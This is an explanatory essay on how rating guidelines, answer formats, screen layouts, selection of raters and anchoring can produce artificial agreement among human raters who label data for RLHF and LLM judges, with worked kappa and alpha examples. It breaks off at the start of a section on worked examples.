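# Artificial agreement among raters: how guidelines, pressure and selection produce consensus, and how to detect it

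## What agreement between raters measures, and when it is genuine

Inter-rater agreement is the extent to which different people give the same items the same labels. Content analysts, who sort newspaper articles and speeches into categories, developed measures of it in the mid-twentieth century, and computational linguists adopted those measures in the 1990s. People who build datasets for artificial intelligence (AI) now routinely report it as a sign that their labels are good. Sometimes they or their readers also take it as a sign that people share a view of what is offensive, harmful or helpful. Agreement can support these conclusions, but it can also come from the wording of the instructions, examples that raters saw first, the removal of raters who disagreed, the choice of whom to ask, or pressure to conform. Agreement that exists only for such reasons is artificial.

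### One reply, from guideline to reward model

Suppose a tenant whose landlord will not return a deposit asks a chatbot how to put pressure on him, and the chatbot suggests posting the landlord's name and home address in a neighbourhood group. The company behind the chatbot pays raters (also called annotators, labellers or crowdworkers) to judge such replies, and gives them a guideline, the written instructions for judging replies. Under this guideline, raters should mark a reply harmful if it could lead to injury, crime or the exposure of private information. Of five raters who read the reply, four mark it harmful and one marks it safe. The company takes the majority vote and files the reply as harmful.

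The label is then used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model on human judgements of its outputs. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, breaks it into three steps. Developers first train a model to follow users' requests. They then collect human judgements and use them to train a separate reward model, which predicts how raters would judge a reply and can score replies that no rater has seen. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its outputs score higher with the reward model. RLHF is now one of several stages in training a chatbot, and in Lambert's account it mostly concerns style and preferences that are hard to quantify.

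From labels like the one above, a reward model can learn to estimate how likely raters are to call a reply harmful. More often raters see two replies and pick the better one. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the usual model for such choices, which bears the names of Bradley and Terry. Each reply gets a score r, and the probability that a rater prefers reply A to reply B is

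P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

Equal scores mean even odds, and a two-point lead means A wins about 88 times in 100. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the raters' choices.

A majority vote discards information about how divided the raters were. Votes of five to none, four to one and three to two all produce the same label. Comparisons can lose similar information. According to *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (2023), developers often reduce a ranking to one chosen and one rejected reply and drop the distance between them. Unless the company keeps the individual votes, an agreement statistic may be the only remaining record of the raters' disagreement.

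### What the statistics compute

The simplest statistic is percentage agreement, the share of items to which two raters give the same label. Its weakness is that it includes agreement that occurs by chance. Two raters who choose between "harmful" and "safe" by tossing coins will match on about half the replies. Chance agreement rises when one label is much more common than the other. In *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, Artstein and Poesio (2008) give an example in which 95 per cent of the items are of one kind. Two raters who label at random in those proportions match on 90.5 per cent of the items, so an observed agreement of 90 per cent would be slightly worse than chance.

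Cohen's kappa, from 1960, takes the free share out:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

Here p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement expected if each rater assigned labels in their usual proportions without looking at the items. The numerator is the raters' agreement beyond chance, and the denominator is the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means less agreement than expected by chance.

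Suppose two raters label 100 replies. They agree that 40 are harmful and 40 are safe, and they split on the other 20, ten in each direction. Observed agreement is 80 per cent. Each rater has used each label 50 times, so p_e = 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50, and κ = 0.30/0.50 = 0.60. In a second batch of 100, harm is rare. The raters agree that 85 replies are safe and 5 are harmful, and they split on the other 10, five in each direction. Observed agreement rises to 90 per cent. But each rater has now used "safe" 90 times and "harmful" 10 times, so p_e = 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and κ falls to 0.08/0.18 = 0.44.

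The fall reflects weaker agreement about which replies were harmful. In the balanced batch, both raters flagged 40 of the 60 replies that at least one of them called harmful. In the rare-harm batch, they both flagged only 5 of 15. Most of the 90 per cent agreement comes from easy replies that nobody would have flagged.

Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of the disagreement observed among the raters to the disagreement expected if the labels had nothing to do with the items. Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, recommend it over kappa because it can handle any number of raters, missing labels and ordered scales, on which small disagreements count less than large ones. In their example, five observers judged on a four-point scale how newspaper articles portrayed a candidate's chances. The same judgements gave an alpha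 of 0.76 when the scale was treated as ordered and 0.48 when its points were treated as unrelated categories. Hayes and Krippendorff also object that kappa calculates its baseline from each rater's own label proportions, so two raters who use the labels in different proportions can score higher than two who use them in similar proportions.

An older coefficient, Bennett's S, assumes that by chance every label would be equally likely. The four statistics treat the two batches as follows.

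| | Balanced batch | Rare-harm batch |
|---|---|---|
| Both harmful / both safe / split | 40 / 40 / 20 | 5 / 85 / 10 |
| Percentage agreement | 80% | 90% |
| Cohen's κ | 0.60 | 0.44 |
| Krippendorff's α | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Bennett's S | 0.60 | 0.80 |

A researcher can therefore choose a statistic that makes the rare-harm batch look good, though there may also be an honest reason to report it. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), three human experts agreed on 92.6 per cent of labels and still had low kappas. The paper attributes this to most items belonging to the class "correct", and adds a version of kappa that adjusts for the imbalance. The same problem occurs when language models act as raters (LLM judges). The three judges in *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025) agreed often on one lopsided category, yet their kappa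 averaged 0.118 over all comparisons. That paper cites 0.60 as a common industry cutoff for strong agreement, which the balanced batch would just reach and the rare-harm batch would not. In *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to these measures, James (2026) warns that no such threshold is universally accepted and treats agreement as an indicator whose meaning depends on the task and the data.

### Why the number cannot explain the agreement

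All of these statistics use only the labels. The balanced batch, with its counts of 40, 40 and 20 and its κ of 0.60, could come from two raters who read every reply carefully and alone. The same numbers could come from two raters who sat side by side, grew up with the same taboos, or followed a guideline that lists each forbidden topic. They could also come from a pool (the set of raters whose labels enter the data) after the company had removed everyone who disagreed.

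*Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (He, Leng and colleagues, 2025) effectively demonstrates this. The researchers took sets of labels from several human raters, replaced one human at a time with a language model, and recomputed alpha. On a collection of film ratings, agreement was statistically equivalent with and without the model (p = 0.004), even though the model had never watched a film and so presumably based its ratings on something different from what the viewers used. On a collection of political fact-checks, the researchers could not establish equivalence (p = 0.155).

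Agreement also does not establish that the raters are right. Artstein and Poesio note that two observers may share a prejudice and both be wrong. Raters who make the same errors may provide less evidence than the same number of independent raters would.

Klaus Krippendorff, who devised alpha, therefore sets conditions on how the labels are produced. In *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*, he says that raters must work independently, without discussing the task, and must have the same written instructions and nothing else. They should also be ordinary enough for others to replace them. He says that researchers inflate agreement when they pick raters who know each other well or have a stake in the result, train them thoroughly without recording the training, let them discuss how to read the instructions, or settle doubtful cases by consensus. Agreement is supposed to show that strangers elsewhere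 would produce the same data from the same instructions. If two raters settled the hard cases by talking them over, their agreement depends partly on that conversation, which another laboratory can't reproduce from the instructions.

Common practice is looser. In *Evaluating Feedback Focus and Pedagogical Adaptivity in LLM-Generated Feedback on Student Writing* (2026), a new rater labelled 60 items from earlier pilot rounds and settled disagreements with one of the original raters by discussion. All three raters then labelled the 100 items used to measure agreement. This is a sensible way to get consistent labels, and the paper describes it openly. But the resulting figure measures agreement among these three raters after that discussion, so it is weaker evidence of how consistently raters would label using the written guideline alone.

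Even Krippendorff's rule deliberately allows one cause of agreement, the instructions given to the raters, because he wants to know whether those instructions work. Anyone who wants to learn what the raters themselves think needs a further test.

### What would persist

Agreement is genuine if it would persist when raters from the relevant population judged independently, under other reasonable wordings and without being penalised for dissent. It is artificial if it exists only because of the wording, the examples, the filtering, the choice of raters or pressure. Four of five raters called the chatbot's advice about the landlord harmful. Whether that agreement is genuine depends on whether four of five would still do so if the guideline didn't mention private information, if the raters were tenants, or landlords, and if marking "safe" didn't put a rater's job at risk. Because the definition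 concerns what would happen under changed conditions, labels that a company collected in a single way can give reason for suspicion but seldom show whether agreement is genuine. Agreement can also be genuine to different degrees, since 80 per cent agreement might drop to 70 under another wording, or to 52.

*Common Law Annotations* (Lee, DeLucia and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment that comes close to varying only the wording of the guidelines. Pairs of researchers each wrote their own guideline for scoring the same chatbot replies on appropriateness, information content and humanlikeness. Two pairs labelled, discussed and relabelled until their average κ reached 0.7, a level that many in the field accept as sufficient. Each pair agreed better internally than with the other pair, because they had come to interpret the words differently. For information content, one pair looked at how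 specific a reply was, the other at its length and correctness. Crowdworkers then used the two guidelines. On humanlikeness, κ was 0.19 among those using the first guideline, 0.30 among those using the second, and only 0.09 between the two groups. On appropriateness, the corresponding figures were 0.37, 0.58 and 0.37. So agreement on appropriateness held up fairly well when the wording changed, while agreement on humanlikeness mostly did not. The experiment is small, and the researchers who wrote the guidelines also wrote the paper, but these limitations don't easily explain the difference between the categories.

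Miller (2013), in *When is consensus knowledge based?*, addresses a related philosophical question, which is when an outsider may infer from a consensus among scientists that they know something. Miller argues that the inference is justified when knowledge is the best explanation of the consensus, better than luck, a common bias, or motives unrelated to the evidence. Miller gives three conditions for this. Social calibration means that everyone who joins the consensus accepts the same standards of evidence and the same basic terms. Apparent consilience of evidence means that different kinds of evidence seem to support the same conclusion. Social diversity means that the people who agree come from varied positions in society.

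Much of the definition above has a counterpart in Miller's account. Its reference to the relevant population corresponds to social diversity, which Miller illustrates with a thought experiment. Epidemiology and chemistry both support a consensus that passive smoking does not cause lung cancer, but it then emerges that tobacco companies funded all the studies. The evidence on paper is unchanged, yet the companies' money now explains the consensus better than knowledge does. The requirement that dissent carry no penalty matches Miller's exclusion of consensus that people form for reasons other than evidence. One example of such consensus is a 1956 report by the US National Academy of Sciences on atomic radiation. The geneticists who drafted it disagreed considerably about safe doses and hid their disagreement, partly because they feared that physicists would take over the subject.

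Alvin Goldman, whom Miller discusses, argued that a second opinion adds weight only to the extent that the second person reached it independently, so a thousand followers of a guru add no weight to the guru's opinion. Miller objects, fairly, that this is too strict, since people who argue a question through often reach a better-founded answer than any of them would have reached alone. Three pharmacists who confer about a dose will probably do better than three who do not, but their agreement afterwards is weak evidence of what each would have said alone. A careful project can have raters record a first judgement in private, calculate agreement from those judgements, and then have the raters confer to decide the label.

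Social calibration is in tension with the demand that agreement survive other wordings. Miller takes up Steve Fuller's point that opinion pollsters do not check that everyone understands the question alike, and that a paraphrase can change how many people agree. If raters mean different things by "harmful", their agreement is partly an accident, so a guideline that specifies the meaning can make agreement more informative. This is why the definition refers to *reasonable* wordings, those that keep the question the same. Telling raters that harm to third parties counts clarifies the question about the landlord, but telling them that posting a home address is always harmful answers it for them. Real guidelines contain plenty of both, and the line between them is blurred.

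The definition has no counterpart to consilience, so genuine agreement can be wrong. For about thirty years from the mid-1950s, doctors agreed that excess acid caused stomach ulcers. Miller traces the error to the standing of the scientist who seemed to have refuted the bacterial theory, a view of physiology that made bacteria in the stomach implausible, and drug companies with patients on long-term antacids. Because these supports were independent, the consensus might well have survived a change of wording or a new sample of doctors, and so counted as genuine. Meeting the definition shows that a judgement is the raters' own, but other evidence is needed to show that it is true.

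### It depends on the claim

Whether artificial agreement is a fault depends on what people claim it shows. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles that raters can play when developers train a model on their judgements. Raters may extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to decide. They may give evidence about facts or about what a community believes and prefers. Or they may hold authority as a representative group whose decisions bind the developer to some degree because of who its members are. The roles call for different raters, questions and checks. One such check is the gold item, which has an answer fixed in advance.

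| Role of the raters | Whom to select | What to ask | How to check the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extend the designers' judgement | People likely to judge as the designers would; drop those who diverge too far | What best fits company policy | Gold items from the designers; agreement between raters |
| Give evidence about facts | People with knowledge of the subject | Whether, given what they know, the output is true | Agreement between raters |
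| Give evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who read the community well | Whether most people would find it offensive | Avoid gold items and agreement statistics |
| Hold authority | A random and representative group | Whether the system should be able to produce it | Avoid gold items and agreement statistics |

The advice to avoid agreement statistics in the lower half of the table follows from the roles. If a town is split sixty to forty on whether a joke is offensive, a representative sample of raters will be split too, so a pool with a κ of 0.9 misrepresents the town. For the same reason, Coyne would have developers pass on the share of raters who said yes when they are measuring a community's view, though a majority label is enough for company policy.

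"Is this reply harmful?" combines several of these questions. Whether publishing a landlord's address tends to lead to harassment is a question of fact, whether local people would think it fair is a question of community standards, and whether the company wants its product to suggest it is a question of policy. Coyne proposes splitting such questions and collecting labels separately for each. When instructions don't specify the rater's role, each rater is left to choose one, and Coyne suspects that this partly explains the low agreement that many projects report. This is plausible, but Coyne bases it on a reading of published papers and calls for studies of how far instructions change the way raters approach their task.

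Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, distinguish descriptive guidelines, which invite raters to apply their own views, from prescriptive guidelines, which set out one view and ask raters to apply it. In a small experiment, they randomly assigned 60 raters to three groups of 20, and every group labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. The first group said whether they personally felt a post was hateful. The second group said whether it met the criteria for hate speech, and received detailed guidelines. The control group answered the same question as the second, but received only a short definition.

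| Group | Average percentage agreement | Fleiss' κ (kappa for more than two raters) |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Prescriptive, detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Control, short definition only | 72.5% | 0.15 |

The raters were randomly assigned to groups, so the detailed guidelines are by far the most likely cause of the increase from 0.15 to 0.78. Asking about "criteria" and adding a definition had no effect on their own; the control raters disagreed about largely the same posts as the raters who relied on their feelings. By the definition above, most of the agreement in the prescriptive group is artificial.

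For some users that is a success. A social media company, for example, has to apply one policy to everyone. Röttger and colleagues mention the 300 pages of rules for Facebook's moderators that a whistleblower passed on in 2021. If raters disagree under a prescriptive guideline, either a rater made a mistake or the rules have a gap, and the company can fix both. Disagreement under a descriptive guideline may be an error or an honest difference of belief. A low κ doesn't distinguish between them, and at best it measures how subjective the task is.

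So a guideline that makes raters apply a company's policy in the same way works as intended. The mistake is to present the result as public opinion by reporting that people agree on what is hateful in 94% of cases, when raters who used their own judgment reached a κ of 0.20. Coyne calls this kind of mismatch misattribution and considers it more than a descriptive error, because a developer who claims to have followed independent raters, but steered them throughout, seems to shift responsibility onto them for the developer's own choices.

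A prescriptive guideline sets out a view in writing, where outsiders can read it and object, but the labels alone don't show that view. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) points out that raters normally keep no record of which rule led them to which label, and proposes that they note it every time. A researcher who downloads the data with neither these notes nor the guideline finds a column headed "hateful" and cannot tell whose judgement it holds.

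## How instructions and answer options produce agreement

Guideline writers usually start by defining the concept, then settle the hard cases, fix the answers that raters may give, and revise the text until raters agree. Each step removes disagreement. Removing confusion does no harm, but some of the disagreement reflects different views, and whether losing those matters depends on what the labels are for. The finished labels look the same either way, so one has to check at each step which kind of disagreement was removed.

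### Defining the concept

In the landlord example, a guideline saying that harm to third parties counts clears up a misunderstanding, while a rule that posting a home address is always harmful decides the case. Under that rule, a rater who thinks that landlords who keep deposits deserve to be named will mark the reply harmful because the rule requires it. His opinion hasn't changed, but the data no longer show it.

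Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP*, found that crowdworkers agreed most when the instruction gave them a specific test for what to mark. Three workers read each of 100 film reviews, were told whether it was positive or negative, and marked the words that mattered. The study compared seven versions of the instruction. Four were vague and asked for the "words" or "parts" that "support" the verdict or are "critical for predicting" it. Two more added worked examples to a vague version, which did not help. The seventh, which produced the highest agreement, told workers to mark a word if removing it would make them less confident of the verdict. Chiang and Lee had already screened out careless workers, so the low agreement under the other versions probably came from the vague wording.

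Most of the disagreement that disappeared was presumably confusion, since few people have strong views about which words in a film review matter. But the test also changed the question. In "a dull, tedious, lifeless film", all three adjectives support the verdict, yet removing any one of them leaves it just as clear. Workers who applied the test marked 21 per cent of the words in a review on average, compared with 29 to 38 per cent under the vague instructions. Agreement between workers with different instructions was mostly poor.

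The instruction also partly determined which explanation method looked best. These methods pick out the words that drove a language model's decision, and researchers compare those words with the marks. Against the marks from the removal test, a method called Integrated Gradients ranked first of five, with an agreement score of 0.47. Against the marks of workers whose examples showed long phrases, it scored 0.34, behind two other methods at 0.41.

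Chiang and Lee also tried the seven instructions on short commonsense questions, where most of their findings about agreement did not hold. Agreement was higher to begin with, and they suggest this may be because people share common sense more widely than taste in films. A definition therefore had less disagreement to remove.

### Settling the hard cases

Definitions don't cover every item, so raters soon rely on precedent. Two raters disagree about an item, talk it over, adopt a rule, and apply the rule to the next item like it. Lee and colleagues compare this to common law, which develops case by case and differs from country to country. Their six pairs of researchers all began with the same one-line definitions and the same five-point scale, yet two of the pairs came to interpret "information content" very differently.

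The pairs worked in batches of 50 replies, with a recorded half-hour discussion between attempts. Pairs 1 and 2 relabelled each batch until they reached a κ of 0.7. The other four pairs moved to new replies after every discussion, whatever their score, and none reached 0.7.

That contrast matters more than the threshold. A person who relabels replies after discussing them is partly remembering the discussion. When pairs 1 and 2 moved to new replies, their agreement dropped, but they got back to 0.7 in fewer attempts than the first time. Apparently they had learned some rules that also applied to the new replies, along with verdicts that applied only to the old ones.

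In the recordings, pairs 3 and 6 scored information content by counting only the new information in the reply, so a short stock phrase scored low. Pairs 4 and 5 also considered the prompt, and gave at least 3 out of 5 to a relevant reply that added nothing new. For humanlikeness, pairs 3 and 6 ignored the prompt, so a reply that merely repeated a line of it could score high, while pairs 4 and 5 marked such a reply down. The researchers needed a convention and picked one, much as a country picks which side of the road to drive on. None of them was confused, and it's hard to believe that any of them held strong views on the matter. Such a convention does no harm unless someone reports it as a discovery about which replies are informative.

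Among crowdworkers who used the guidelines of the four later pairs, the average κ came out as follows.

| | Appropriateness | Information content | Humanlikeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers using the same guideline | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.37 |
| Workers using different guidelines | 0.38 | 0.22 | 0.22 |

As with the first two guidelines, changing the guideline reduced agreement less on appropriateness than on humanlikeness. Lee and colleagues admitted only workers who had reached a κ above 0.7 with a guideline's writers on a trial batch, so some of the agreement in the upper row comes from selection. The workers also don't seem to have relied mainly on the written rules. On humanlikeness, agreement was 0.23 between workers using guidelines 3 and 6 and 0.27 between those using 5 and 6, whose writers had adopted opposite rules. If the workers had followed the written rules, the first pair should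 have agreed far better than the second. Much of the precedent from the conversations may never have been written down, which is a reason to doubt that an outsider can learn from a published guideline how the labels were produced.

Two groups of raters can diverge even when agreement within each group is high. Lee and colleagues cite SummEval, a dataset of scored summaries, in which crowdworkers agreed reasonably well with each other, as did experts, but the two groups' scores were uncorrelated.

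### Wording, and people without opinions

Someone must then word the question and decide which answers count. In a classic polling experiment around 1940, the American researcher Donald Rugg compared two versions of a question about speeches against democracy. According to CBS News, 75 per cent of Americans would "not allow" such speeches, but only 54 per cent would "forbid" them, although the two answers have the same practical effect. Two Americans picked at random would give the same answer about 50 per cent of the time on the "forbid" question and about 62.5 per cent of the time on the "allow" question (0.75² + 0.25² = 0.625).

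In a split-ballot experiment, survey researchers randomly assign respondents to different wordings of a question. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser revived the design in the 1970s, and their experiments included Rugg's two verbs. In *Question Wording as an Independent Variable in Survey Analysis* (1977), they examined not only the totals but also how answers vary with education, and found in national samples that the tone of a word could change that relationship too. So a change of verb can alter which groups appear to disagree, as well as how many people do.

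Changing a verb may change so many people's answers because many of them had no opinion to begin with. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse examined answers that the same Americans had given in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On some issues, such as whether the government should leave housing and electric power to private business, many people changed sides between interviews, with no overall trend. Converse concluded that a minority held a firm view and that the rest gave a more or less random answer because someone had asked for one. Such answers are now known as non-attitudes.

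Guessing lowers agreement when the guesses are random and raises it only when something pushes them in the same direction. Suppose ten raters must say whether a reply about a foreign land reform is biased. Four know the subject and split evenly, and six know nothing about it. If the six guess at random, the ten will probably divide fairly evenly. If the question is "Does this reply show bias?" and the six answer yes because the question mentions bias, the count is eight to two, and the majority makes the reply look clearly biased. If the raters also have a "don't know" option, some of the six will choose it, which makes the even split among the informed raters easier to see.

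For this reason, Effortmark's *Book review* (2011) of Schuman and Presser's later book on the same experiments concludes that anyone who wants informed opinion should offer a "don't know" option. In the 1977 results, offering a no-opinion answer mainly changed the totals and had a more limited effect on how answers varied with education. Rating tasks often lack this option because the buyer has paid for a label on every item.

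Acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a statement whatever its content, works the same way. Some raters who agree that a reply is harmful would also have agreed that it was safe. Schuman and Presser tested, among other choices, whether to use agree-disagree statements, and this choice could also affect how answers related to education. In *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning*, a course for survey researchers, Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter (2026) list acquiescence among the survey problems likely to recur in labelling. The usual remedy is to make raters choose between "harmful" and "safe", or to present both versions of the statement and see whether majorities agree with each.

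A rival to Converse's explanation is that people do have a view, and both questions measure it equally well, but "forbid" sounds drastic, so people need a stronger view to answer "yes" to it. In the experiments behind *The meanings of 'yes' and 'no'*, respondents with similar attitudes expressed them differently depending on the verb, and were more willing to answer "no, not forbid" than "yes, allow". *Wording Effects in Survey Research* (2010), a meta-analysis of such experiments, also found that people tend to answer "no" to "forbid" questions.

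If raters have no opinion, their agreement tells us nothing about what they think of the items. If the wording has only changed how strongly they must hold a view before answering yes, their agreement reflects a real view, but a mild leaning can look like near-unanimity. Self-consistency, meaning how often a rater gives the same answer to the same item on two occasions, helps to distinguish the two accounts, since raters without opinions should change their answers more often. Both accounts probably apply in most rating tasks, in proportions that depend on how much the raters know or care about the subject.

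### The layout of the task

Labels can change even when the wording of the instructions stays the same. Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023), in *Annotation Sensitivity*, had 917 crowdworkers label 3,000 tweets for hate speech and offensive language. All the workers read the same definitions and examples, but each was randomly assigned to one of five screen layouts. Under each layout, every tweet received three labels for hate speech and three for offensive language.

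| Layout | Offensive | Hateful |
|---|---|---|
| A: both questions on one screen, tick all that apply | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| B: separate screens for each tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| C: separate screens for each tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| D: all tweets for hate speech, then all for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| E: all tweets for offensive language, then all for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

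The single screen gave the lowest share of both labels. Survey researchers would suspect satisficing, or settling for an answer that is good enough, because workers can finish a tweet with a single tick on one screen but have to consider each question on separate screens. When workers went through the whole batch twice, each label was more common in the first pass than in the second, and Kern and colleagues suggest that fatigue may have made the second-pass labels worse. They also suspect that most projects use layout A because it needs the fewest clicks. These effects have little to do with workers' views of hate speech, though Kern and colleagues note from earlier survey research that questions of opinion are more sensitive to such effects than questions of fact.

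The share of labels is the firmest result here. Kern and colleagues also compared each tweet's majority label across layouts, and for hate speech Krippendorff's alpha was between 0.48 and 0.60. Some of this low agreement is ordinary noise, because two new groups of three workers using the same layout would often disagree too.

The layout had a modest effect on trained models. Kern and colleagues trained language models on each set of labels to recognise offensive tweets, then tested them on labels from all five layouts. Balanced accuracy, which gives offensive and inoffensive tweets equal weight, ranged from 77.2 per cent for models trained on layout A to 80.2 per cent for layout C. Models did not do best on labels from their own layout, which suggests that the layouts did not each give workers a distinct idea of offence. For hate speech, models trained on different layouts agreed with each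 other at alphas of 0.75 to 0.84, well above the agreement between the majority labels. Training probably averaged out much of the noise in the labels and left a smaller difference caused by the layout.

### One winner, or several acceptable replies

RLHF often restricts answers more drastically, by making a rater who sees several replies choose the best one. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked what happens when raters may accept as many replies as they like. Their example is the date of Malaysia's independence, which could be given as 1957, when Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaya joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia. A rater may find both answers acceptable, but a forced choice records only one.

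Twenty Malaysians judged three AI replies to each of 107 prompts on locally sensitive subjects such as religion, language and privacy. For each prompt, three randomly assigned participants marked each reply acceptable or not and gave a short reason. In 85 prompts (79 per cent), at least two of the three participants accepted more than one reply. A system that keeps only the most accepted reply would discard any other replies that a majority accepted, which Chua and colleagues call hidden consensus. They argue that it reflects different cultural, historical and practical frames, each valid in its own terms.

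The 79 per cent needs a baseline. Participants accepted 625 of 963 replies, so p, the chance that a given participant accepts a given reply, is about 0.649. If they accepted replies independently at that rate, with no regard to content, the chance that at least two of three accept a particular reply would be

q = p³ + 3p²(1 − p) ≈ 0.717,

and the chance that at least two of the three replies to a prompt pass that bar would be

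q³ + 3q²(1 − q) ≈ 0.805.

That comes to 86 prompts out of 107, and the study found 85, so generous acceptance alone would produce almost exactly the headline figure. In a stricter check by Chua and colleagues, 23 prompts had more than one reply that all three participants accepted, and the same calculation gives about 20.

A second finding may have a similar explanation. The replies were labelled A, B and C. When Chua and colleagues kept one winner per prompt, A won 57 prompts, B 36 and C 14, even though B had more acceptances in total than A. They take this as a sign that picking a winner misrepresents which replies have the broadest support. But 44 of the prompts had no unique winner, so the result depends heavily on the tie-breaking rule. Suppose that participants accepted A, B and C independently at each letter's overall rate, and that ties went to the earlier letter. A would then win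 about 58 prompts, B 35 and C 14, so alphabetical tie-breaking could explain A's apparent dominance.

The counts can't distinguish distinct cultural views from a general readiness to accept replies. This doesn't mean that participants accepted replies at random, and the written reasons that Chua and colleagues quote are sensible. But the set-up encouraged acceptance, partly because the instructions told participants that there was no single correct answer and that they could accept any number of replies. The replies were also often similar. The AI models were supposed to agree, disagree and stay balanced, but on sensitive prompts they often drifted towards the same cautious position, and someone who accepts one cautious reply will probably accept a similar one. Showing distinct views would require acceptances that vary with people's backgrounds, and 20 participants, some of them the only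 member of their group, are too few for that.

Whether or not culture is involved, picking one winner discards replies that most raters found acceptable. Chua and colleagues suspect that forced choices create the convergence that RLHF assumes, although they had no forced-choice group for comparison. A rater who likes two replies equally and has to pick one may decide by length or by which came first. If most raters break the tie the same way, the data will show a clear preference for a reply that nobody thought was better, and a reward model trained on those choices will score it higher.

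### Revising until raters agree

The last step is to repeat the others. Raters try the guideline on a small batch, and the writers look at the disagreements, amend the text and try again. For *ReasoningShield* (2025), a tool for detecting unsafe reasoning in language models, three experts labeled 50 samples separately, which gave a κ of 0.71, and then discussed the discrepancies until κ reached 0.80. *To Err Is Human; To Annotate, SILICON?* (2024) recommends several rounds of revision as a normal part of reaching a high κ. It takes its procedure for writing guidelines from Lee and colleagues, who had used it to show how groups diverge.

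A good process for revising guidelines tries to separate disagreement caused by confusion about the instructions from disagreement with other causes. For *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?*, Ke, Wang and colleagues (2026) had ten professional raters try about 50 samples from each of seven tasks. They collected the raters' questions, gave everyone the same answers, and revised the guideline. Five raters then labelled each of 1,500 samples per task without seeing one another's labels. Fleiss' κ still ranged from 0.39, for a yes-or-no task about the privacy of medical information, to 0.84, for sorting bills into 31 categories, so having more answers to choose from did not make agreement harder. Ke and colleagues infer that the remaining disagreement reflects the difficulty of the tasks. This is reasonable, but they did not test it directly, and raters can also misread a revised guideline.

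A κ measured on the batch that raters have just discussed is a poor guide to their agreement on the next batch, as the drop in Lee and colleagues' experiment showed. A better check is to give the finished guideline to new raters. For *ShiJianBench* (2026), a test of AI investment advisers, two raters who had not helped write the guideline labelled 30 conversations and agreed at 0.90 on logic and 0.78 on realism, compared with 0.75 and 0.71 for the original pair. The sample is small, but the result suggests that raters could apply the written instructions without having taken part in the original pair's discussions. This check can't show whether a different team would have written the same instructions.

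The fullest recent argument for raising agreement on purpose comes from Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Thomson*, the report on an AI model that Thomson Reuters built mainly for legal, tax and news work. They use LLM judges to score the model's answers, and they test those judges against labels from human experts. Their recommended procedure runs as follows:

1. Recruit narrow specialists, since a good tax lawyer may know little about securities.
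2. Draft the guideline and screen it for known weaknesses, such as ambiguous definitions and missing edge cases. Chen and colleagues cite a review that found at least one such weakness in 77 per cent of published guidelines.
3. Put together a trial batch that is deliberately full of hard cases.
4. Have the experts label it alone, and only then discuss it and amend the guideline.
5. Label the full set, calculate agreement, and send back only the disputed items for the experts to reconcile.
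6. Let a neutral expert settle any deadlock, so that the more stubborn arguer does not win by default.

The reconciled labels become the standard that the LLM judge must match. Chen and colleagues argue that if experts contradict one another because the instructions are unclear, nobody can tell whether a judge that disagrees with them is wrong. Experts are also scarce and expensive, so it is cheaper to find a bad definition in a trial batch than after a thousand labels. This is convincing for a question like whether a cited document supports a claim, because there is usually a right answer, and two lawyers who disagree have probably read the rule or the document differently. The order of the steps also helps, because the experts commit to their answers before they hear each other's. Chen and colleagues publish no agreement figures from before and after the procedure, so it is unknown how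 much it helps.

The case is weaker when competent people still disagree after they have understood everything. A sample question in *Thomson* is how a Scottish court would probably rule on whether a claim came too late. Two good lawyers may disagree about that, and reconciling their answers produces a single label but no more knowledge of what the court will do. An LLM judge that sides with the lawyer who gave way is then counted as mistaken. Chen and colleagues partly allow for this by incorporating the experts' patterns of disagreement into the judge's criteria, but the reconciled label still doesn't show that the experts disagreed.

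A guideline can instead give ambiguous cases their own answer. For *RuleSafe-VL* (2026), a test of how AI models apply content rules to images and text, raters discussed a trial batch to agree on criteria, including when to call a case "underdetermined". The discussion was explicitly not meant to force agreement on ambiguous cases, and the published statistics exclude the trial items. In one of the legal datasets that Chen and colleagues use, crowdworkers voted on whether an insurance policy covered a given claim, and where they were badly split, the correct answer is "it's ambiguous".

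## How examples and machine suggestions pull raters together

Most guidelines contain worked examples, and labelling software often fills in an answer for the rater to check. Both can act as anchors, meaning that raters see an answer before judging and shift their own judgement towards it. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman introduced the idea of anchoring in 1974, when they showed that even an uninformative number can shift people's numerical estimates.

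In the usual account, people start from the anchor and adjust towards their own view, but stop too soon. Suppose two raters score the advice about the landlord for harm on a ten-point scale. Alone, one would give it 3 and the other 7. If both first see a suggested score of 8, and each moves only halfway from there to their own view, they will give it 5.5 and 7.5. The gap between their scores shrinks from four points to two, although neither rater has influenced the other. A suggestion of 1 would also have halved the gap, so a bad anchor can produce as much agreement as a good one. These raters still meet Krippendorff's condition that they work without discussing the task.

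### Worked examples in the guideline

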